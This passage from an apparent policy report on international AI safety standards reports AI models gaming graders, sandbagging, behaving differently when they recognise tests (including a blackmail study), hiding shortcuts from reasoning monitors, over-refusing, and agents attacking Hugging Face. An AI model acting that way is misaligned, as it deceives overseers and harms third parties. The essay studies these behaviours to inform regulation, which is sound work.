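Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. CAISI, as the American institute was called until October, searched its records and found agents that had come across leaked solutions or tricked the automatic grader. The lower bound is reliable only if somebody checks how the model got its answer.

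### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to.

Models were already good at spotting tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether several models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

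In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic measured how much a model's behavior can depend on whether it believes it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company, learned that an executive was about to replace it, and could blackmail him over an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers didn't control what the model wrote. But a standard that relied on the runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested would have made it look far safer than it was.

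According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's newest large model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, though how much this affects the results is unclear. In one case the model decided against sabotaging a compiler, reasoning that otherwise "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason is worrying because the model might decide differently if it didn't expect researchers to report what it did.

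Anthropic's results are ambiguous for the same reason. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published automated misalignment scores (lower is better) that fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model he compared, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Larger models may really behave better, but Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of evaluations makes the scores harder to interpret.

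A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game in which one team trained some models to sandbag and another tried ten ways of identifying them, but could not do so reliably. The second team's best method was to train a suspect model briefly on a correct answer, which brought back the hidden ability. But this also improved some models that were not sandbagging, causing false alarms.

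Making tests more realistic helps, but it is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still named the institute and identified one of its human operators. In September OpenAI proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Europe responded to Volkswagen's cheating by adding emissions tests on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI would be examining records of real use, which developers hold and outsiders can seldom see.

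### What 10²⁶ operations means

Because testing is so uncertain, legislators tend to start with something easier to count, the number of operations used to train a model. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take a little over three months to perform them.

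President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the number into American policy by requiring companies to tell the government about models above it. No known model had reached that level, so the rule would apply only to the next generation and would not affect universities and small companies. Developers could also estimate the figure before training, when there was no model to test. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same number in SB 53 later that year.

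It seemed reasonable to expect frontier models to grow past the 10²⁶ threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 shows that the expectation was largely wrong. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and IT之家 reported that many used far fewer. California's requirement that developers publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to models below that threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could train an equally capable model and publish nothing. Outsiders learned this only because Anthropic told them, so a regulator that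 trusted public estimates of computation might have assumed the law covered these models.

A fixed compute threshold fails because training keeps getting more efficient, a trend that the research group Epoch AI measures. At the rate cited in the draft superintelligence treaty, abilities that took 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would, within three years, take fewer than even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

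A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones, and it would need lowering again every year. The EU has a better safeguard, because the Commission can designate a model below its training threshold as a systemic risk based on the model's abilities. California relies on a state agency, which from January 2027 must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature still has to act on the advice.

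### Other places to draw the line

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before the second. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in efficiency. Pachocki wants developers to use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

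Kaplan answered with figures for OpenAI's older models, which IT之家 reported. The last column is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 is much more capable because of the second stage of its training. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan adds that limiting only the first stage could push developers to rely more on the second, where badly designed rewards can encourage reward hacking.

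Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but these objections are sound, and people outside both companies make similar ones. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare, but he still thinks the measure is useful. A regulator could use it as a warning that a big jump is coming, but it would work badly as the only limit.

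A capability index is closer to what matters, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale. A rise from 130 to 140 may therefore be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150. This is a serious objection to any rule that limits how fast capabilities may grow, but it matters less for a threshold, which only requires the index to rank models correctly. A general index can still rank them incorrectly for a particular danger, since a model might write excellent software but know little about viruses.

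Most companies' safety policies therefore set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, but the companies have had trouble telling when a model crosses one. According to a system card quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer help rule out that it had crossed the next threshold. Estimates of how much the model increased people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

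By late 2026 outside investigators were studying the same question. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People can disagree about what counts as "dramatic", but a numerical threshold of twofold acceleration would not have settled the matter either, because it would fall well inside METR's range.

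A government can also regulate developers by size instead of examining each model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach and suggested a threshold based on annual spending on AI research. The rules would cover everything a company above the threshold did, including research models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. California already bases some duties on size, with a revenue threshold of $500 million, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, started by one of OpenAI's founders, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A spending threshold would cover a company like that, but it would miss a developer that spent little because it built on someone else's open-weight model.

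These measures work better together. A low threshold for computation or spending could determine who has to run some inexpensive tests, and the results could determine who has to do more. A small developer whose model failed the tests would lose its exemption. Kaplan also prefers a mixture of capability indexes, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. A mixture is harder to game than a single number, but 150 governments would find it harder to agree on one.

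### One test for every developer

If developers choose their own tests, they can also choose flattering comparisons, which a common test prevents. thezvi noticed that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that the new model always came out ahead.

The AI security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. Part of it puts AI agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat to pass a check without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, followed by three other OpenAI models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 came next at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*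 reported.

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, too large a difference to plausibly be luck. The top four models are all from OpenAI, which suggests that the rate depends on a company's methods as well as the quirks of individual models. So a common test can separate careful developers from careless ones, at least for this behaviour. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less certain, because a different 25 scenarios might narrow or reverse it.

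Deciding where to set the minimum is harder. A maximum cheating rate of 5% would pass the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models and fail the worst models, but its only basis would be the current ranking. Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that had 100 chances a day and took each with a probability of 0.8% would cheat at least once on 55% of days. At a probability of 4.1%, it would cheat at least once on more than 98% of days.

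The cheating test doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would do, or whether a model could help make a weapon. A model that recognised the scenarios as tests might also behave better in them than in real use. GPT-6 Astra, a model closely related to the best performer, attempted more unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations than OpenAI's earlier models.

The ranking also changes with the danger being measured. One of the tracker's 17 criteria is how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Two Gemini 4 models did very well on this, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tests, and its model's poor result is some reassurance that it didn't design them to favor its own models. To combine the 17 results into one safety score,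 a regulator would have to decide how bad cheating is compared with obeying hackers.

### When a requirement spoils its own measure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Training can interfere with this monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

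Counting only the admissions would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. A safety standard could easily lead developers to do on purpose what Google did by mistake. If the law limited how often a model's reasoning could mention breaking a rule, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to mention it.

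The same thing can happen with a measure unrelated to reasoning. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI tested Claude models in 2025, the models avoided false statements by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time. A legal limit on false statements would have rewarded those refusals, although a model that refuses most questions is of little use.

One remedy is to forbid developers to train on the evidence used for monitoring. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automatic graders. Such a rule would keep the measure useful for longer, though perhaps not permanently. Kaplan says Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring if it has a motive, but then does worse on hard tasks.

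Another remedy is to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can train on them. In July 2026 the American standards agency NIST began a programme that evaluates models with data it keeps from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the American government has also run a classified testing process since June. But secrecy makes a test harder to share, and other governments have little reason to accept a verdict when they can't see how the testers reached it. A global standard could publish the method and let a few trusted institutes hold the questions.

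### Can standards bodies keep up?

A standard built around AISI's Zero Energy range would already be out of date, because OpenAI's newest models solve it.

National delegations at ISO and similar organisations work towards consensus on each technical standard. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi of Oxford University interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about whether this process suits advanced AI. The experts praised the organisations' reputation, procedures and broad international membership, but said they struggle with fast and complex technology, with questions of value, and with getting people to take part and then adopt the standards. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that these organisations should deal with well-established "trailing-edge" issues and develop specialist partners for the newest technical ones.

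Their case study was bias in language models, so the conclusion may not apply exactly to weapons or loss of control. For those risks, speed should be a bigger obstacle and disagreement about values a smaller one, because hardly any government wants a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen.

The European Union's experience suggests that even trailing-edge standards can take too long. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The standards were due by April 2025 but were not ready. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. A global minimum could be delayed in the same way if its legal duties had to wait for technical standards.

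Smaller groups have worked faster. Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in about ten months, finishing in July 2025. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies in the United States published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. This was five months after a workshop on the subject and three months after the attack on Hugging Face.

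According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the American document covers an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and so defeats its operator's controls. It also defines a near miss. Other countries could use these definitions as a starting point for the common definition that Bengio requested, but they would need to address the exclusion of actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking. The practices are voluntary, which is one reason the agencies could write them so quickly.

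Test methods still differ between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes don't use standard tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations. It quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, as sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

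The institutes' international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is trying to narrow these differences. In February 2026 it set out the evaluation practices its members agreed on and the questions they had not settled. It met in Seoul in July to continue the work, and open questions remained. Agreement on good practice helps institutes compare their results, but it doesn't establish which result should stop a release.

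Britain wants to move from shared practice towards international standards. On 30 November IBTimes UK reported that AISI was expected to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami, which opens on 14 December. AISI's blog listed no such document on 25 November, and AISI does not appear to have published one by 5 December.

The AI Security Institute's October post on best practice is the best guide to their likely content. In it, the institute says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices that developers use to manage risk, and proposes to work out better ones with the companies and with technical authorities such as its American counterpart. That approach could produce agreed ways to run a test or secure a test environment fairly soon. Governments would still have to choose the thresholds and decide whether to make them compulsory.

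## Would the countries that matter join?

Only governments can make a standard compulsory, and the American and Chinese governments matter most. Almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China, and so are most of the computers that train frontier models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the researchers could identify only 10% to 20% of existing capacity, and companies have built a great deal since.

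The United States and China are much closer in the quality of their models. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In September 2026, Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His former adviser David Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months, which is closer to Epoch AI's average. If a seven-month gap still holds, Chinese developers will match today's best American models around July 2027.

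Other countries matter because developers could move there. In shipping, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, although few of the owners live there. AI companies already train and run models in data centres abroad, so a standard that applied only where the data centres are would encourage companies to choose countries with lax rules. The standard should also apply through the company's home country.

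### If the United States or China stayed out

The risk formula from the case for a common minimum gives a rough idea of what a partial standard could achieve. As an invented example, suppose six American and four Chinese developers each have a 2% annual risk of causing a catastrophic accident, and the standard cuts this to 0.5% for any developer it covers.

| Developers covered | At least one accident in a year |
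|---|---|
| None | 18.3% |
| The four Chinese ones | 13.2% |
| The six American ones | 10.5% |
| All ten | 4.9% |

A standard that covered only the American developers would remove more than two fifths of the risk. But if the Chinese developers cut corners to catch up, and their yearly risk rose from 2% to a little over 4%, the whole benefit would disappear.

If China didn't join, a standard would mainly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. American officials might hold back a model that could guide a novice through making a virus, but a Chinese company might release a similar one as a free download seven months later. Seven months is enough time to repair many software flaws, but probably not to prepare hospitals for a new pandemic. If the United States didn't join, the standard wouldn't cover the most capable models, and each new danger would probably appear first in a country where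 the standard didn't apply.

### What China says and does

At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based global governance system "as soon as possible", with technical standards and emergency arrangements, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also said that technology giants should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's stated position is much closer to a global minimum standard than anything the American government has said.

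Chinese experts accept much of the reasoning too. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), argues that individual countries struggle to constrain AI through their own rules, yet none can escape its effects. It proposes a system centred on the UN, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. China issued a voluntary safety framework in 2024, and the 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a guiding principle.

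China has been more cautious. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September, its foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer says he thinks this reflected the rivalry with the United States more than a permanent position, and that it could change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is plausible, since American companies became much more worried after their own agents attacked outsiders. But a government might keep such an incident secret.

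China had also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which leave AI policy to national governments. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a system based on consensus can't impose anything that China rejects.

China has also set up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. They include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The official summary in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organisation should help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but mentions no duties for developers. The organisation could become a place to negotiate such duties, but it could also produce technical standards that compete with Western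 ones. Fu himself told the Security Council that fragmented standards would endanger global security.

China's agreement would probably be hard to win, partly because Fu wants countries to promote open-source AI, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An effective minimum standard would have to forbid releasing a dangerous model's parameters, which would restrict Chinese companies more than most American ones. The Chinese government may be more flexible about this than its speeches suggest. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models.

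The other demand concerns chips. President Xi Jinping said in July that countries should not stretch the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He was clearly referring to American export controls, which keep the most advanced chips out of China. A limit on computing power that froze today's shares would make the American advantage permanent, so China would have little reason to accept one without easier access to chips. A standard for testing and security would require smaller concessions from China.

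### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, the day after the Security Council debate. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They did not agree on any safety requirement for developers. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up American AI to China, CBS News reported.

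This was still progress. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the leaders agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, which the two governments had not held since May 2024.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other, and the investor Stephen Wu says the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

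The United States and the Soviet Union solved the first of these problems for nuclear weapons. They opened a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Officials therefore knew when they had to call. An AI agreement could similarly cover any agent that enters a computer system in the other country without a person instructing it to.

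Even a well-drafted agreement would fail if a government didn't know what its own companies' agents were doing. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A hotline would have carried no warning during that week, so governments also need domestic rules that require developers to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A common minimum standard would need shared test methods. But Bessent did not say in his prepared remarks whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (13 November 2026).

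Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

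### The G20 route

The G20 includes the United States and China, and Britain will preside over it in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China.

Burnham will inherit whatever G20 leaders decide at the Miami summit, which had not taken place as of 5 December 2026. In September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). If leaders agreed, Burnham could still propose common tests through existing institutes, but a new inspection agency would be harder to justify.

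The G20 has no founding treaty, and its decisions are not legally binding. Its members decide by consensus and then rely on one another to pass national laws. This can work well. In October 2021, G20 leaders endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, which more than 130 countries had accepted. Dozens of them have since written it into law. If a company's home country charged less, other countries could collect the difference, so a country would gain little by staying out.

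The tax agreement is the closest precedent for what Burnham wants, since it set a minimum and let any country charge more. But Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and a year later the participating countries exempted American multinationals from the main rules. An AI standard with a similar exemption would leave out most frontier developers.

### The UN route

The UN includes nearly every country, which gives a standard made there more legitimacy than one from the G20. Its power to bind them depends on which part of the organisation acts:

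- The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but on a subject like AI the resolution is only a recommendation.
- A treaty binds the countries that ratify it, and the United States and China could simply decline.
- The Security Council can bind every member. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision.

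Guterres has chosen a non-binding framework, and the Bridgetown summit did not try to negotiate a text. The American government sent a senior diplomat and Chinese experts were expected to attend, according to Head Topics. Military AI was off the agenda, which probably made attendance easier.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to finish the work. He has said he will recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI, Mediafax reported. His one-year deadline is 23 November 2027, four days before the Manchester summit is due to open. The two efforts could therefore support each other, with the UN agreeing on common definitions and reporting methods and the G20 persuading the countries with frontier developers to put them into law. However, neither the UN nor the G20 can force an unwilling American or Chinese government to do so.

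### Tests as a condition of market access

Countries without frontier developers might get round this problem by regulating what companies sell to them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to combine their markets and admit only models that have passed agreed safety tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a common plan before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Macron similarly said at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

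Together these economies are large enough to influence AI developers. By International Monetary Fund figures for 2025, the EU and the five other countries produced nearly 30% of the world's output, somewhat more than the United States. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales, 30% of it in these countries, would surely spend $100 million on tests and audits to keep that $12 billion.

The EU has often changed how companies behave elsewhere by regulating its own market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C socket worldwide in 2023, before an EU law requiring one took effect. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers everywhere.

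Other companies separated their European business from the rest. Before the same data law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so that the law would not protect them. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that handled images as well as text, blaming unclear regulation.

Whether a rule spreads beyond the market that sets it depends mostly on the cost of keeping two versions. Making two kinds of iPhone costs far more than writing two sets of terms of service. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so rules about how a company trains and protects its models should spread well. Rules about filters or release dates would spread badly, because a company can easily change a filter by country or launch in America first. Setting conditions on market access is therefore a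 promising way to get models tested, but a poor way to slow the AI race.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models offers some early evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it, and a company can hardly secure a model's parameters for European customers only. But these companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the Code changed their practices.

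Open-weight models are the biggest gap. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, but Italians could still download the company's models and run them. A developer that gives its model away may have few sales to lose. The coalition could forbid local companies from offering the model as a service, but this wouldn't stop a criminal from running it on his own computers.

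The threat must also be believable. If a leading American company refused the tests, India or Brazil would have to give up some of the best models available, perhaps while neighbours kept using them. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over the global minimum tax. A coalition's threat would be more believable if its members began with inexpensive tests that companies already run, accepted one another's results and had other suppliers to turn to if a company left.

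### Countries that build no frontier models

Poorer countries have different concerns from the rich countries that might form such a coalition. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, by Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah in the Mail & Guardian, argues that most African countries use frontier models without producing them, yet may suffer more than their share of the fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs. They may also have to live with automated decisions based on foreign data and assumptions. A typical minimum standard doesn't cover many of these harms, so a standard aimed only at catastrophes could fail to win over the people it is meant to protect.

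These countries also had little part in the earlier talks. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were among the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. None of the ten governments that adopted the Seoul declaration was African or Latin American. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that the most exposed countries should help write the rules rather than merely adapt to decisions made elsewhere, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026).

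Countries would need the means to use their say in the standards. Before the summit, the UN's envoy cited the *World Development Report 2026*, which compares about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries with six in low-income ones, Head Topics reported. The World Bank, which publishes the report, classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of those countries cannot have their own team. High-income countries have roughly forty times as many teams per person. These figures measure the ability to respond to incidents, and the ability to test a frontier model is probably even rarer.

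Ohemeng-Boamah wants African governments to press the UN for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safety tests that work across borders, independent evaluators with real access to the models, money for regulators, and a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories. He also wants somebody to rehearse emergency measures, such as isolating a compromised network, before a country needs them.

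Besides protection, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants countries to be able to develop AI that reflects their own priorities. At Bridgetown she called for immediate investment in local infrastructure, more varied data and training for workers to make this possible, according to TechCentral.ie. She also objected to a handful of companies profiting from people's personal data. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, but with fewer than 300,000 people it could hardly staff a testing institute like Britain's.

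A country this small doesn't need to repeat every test. Under the aviation system it can accept another country's certificate, and a good AI standard would work the same way for tests of weapons knowledge or hacking. But some tests have to be local. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail in a language that appears rarely in the training data, and foreign testers may not speak that language. Guterres wants each country to be able to check whether AI systems work safely in its own conditions.

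The UN Secretary-General has proposed a global fund to pay for such skills, and the UN already supports a network of 27 training and research centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He had asked for $3 billion at the New Delhi summit in February. Split equally among 130 developing countries, that would be about $23 million each, which is less than Canada's five-year funding for its own safety institute, and it would also have to cover computers and general training. The money would go further if countries shared regional test centres. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, so poorer countries could be required to meet a standard before they had the money to do so.

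China is already making developing countries a competing offer. In July, Xi promised 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for people from those countries, InfoCom reported, and Chinese open-weight models are free to download. If a standard banned the most capable free models, schools and clinics would lose out in countries whose governments can't afford American subscriptions. Supporters of a minimum standard would probably have to offer those governments cheap access to tested models in return for their votes.

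## Could compliance be checked and enforced?

Those votes would achieve little if governments could accept a standard and then ignore it. To try to prevent this, some international bodies check whether a country has the right laws and enforces them, while others send inspectors into factories and laboratories.

### How banks enforce the rules on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 group of rich countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It cannot fine a bank or a government, and its staff numbered only 65 in 2022, according to CNAS (2022), an American think tank. It works like this:

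1. FATF agrees on rules, currently 40 recommendations, and each country writes them into its own law.
2. Experts from other countries read those laws, visit for about two weeks and judge whether the authorities enforce them.
3. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with a plan of what to fix. The worst cases go on a black list, which in October 2025 consisted of Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.
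4. Banks have to take extra care with high-risk countries. Mistakes are expensive (TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 for failing to stop money laundering), so many banks simply stop doing business there.

This pressure changes laws. In 2022 FATF judged that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper found that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country from abroad by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of FATF's risk group, argues in Fortune (2026) that FATF is a better model for AI than a treaty because it changed behaviour widely without waiting decades for ratification.

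FATF has done much less to stop the crime itself. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That estimate is old, but AI standards could fail in the same way. Nearly every country could pass a law requiring safety tests while developers went on releasing dangerous models.

### Auditing the aviation regulators

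The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also checks governments rather than companies. Since 1999 its auditors have examined national aviation authorities to see whether they employ enough inspectors, license pilots properly and investigate accidents. ICAO publishes a score for each country, and the average has been roughly 70% in recent years. If the auditors find a serious danger that the authority isn't correcting, ICAO publishes a warning.

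ICAO issued a warning about Thailand in June 2015, after auditors found that the country had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand then re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

Flying has become much safer since the audits began. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that a passenger's risk of death per flight fell from one in 2.7 million between 1998 and 2007 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better aircraft and training explain some of that improvement, and nobody knows how much the audits contributed.

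Zeng and colleagues praise how ICAO and its maritime counterpart combine common standards, accident investigation and audits, but they conclude that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution. One difference is that officials can inspect an aircraft where it lands or turn it away, whereas an AI agent can break into a foreign company without passing any official.

### Inspecting nuclear and chemical sites

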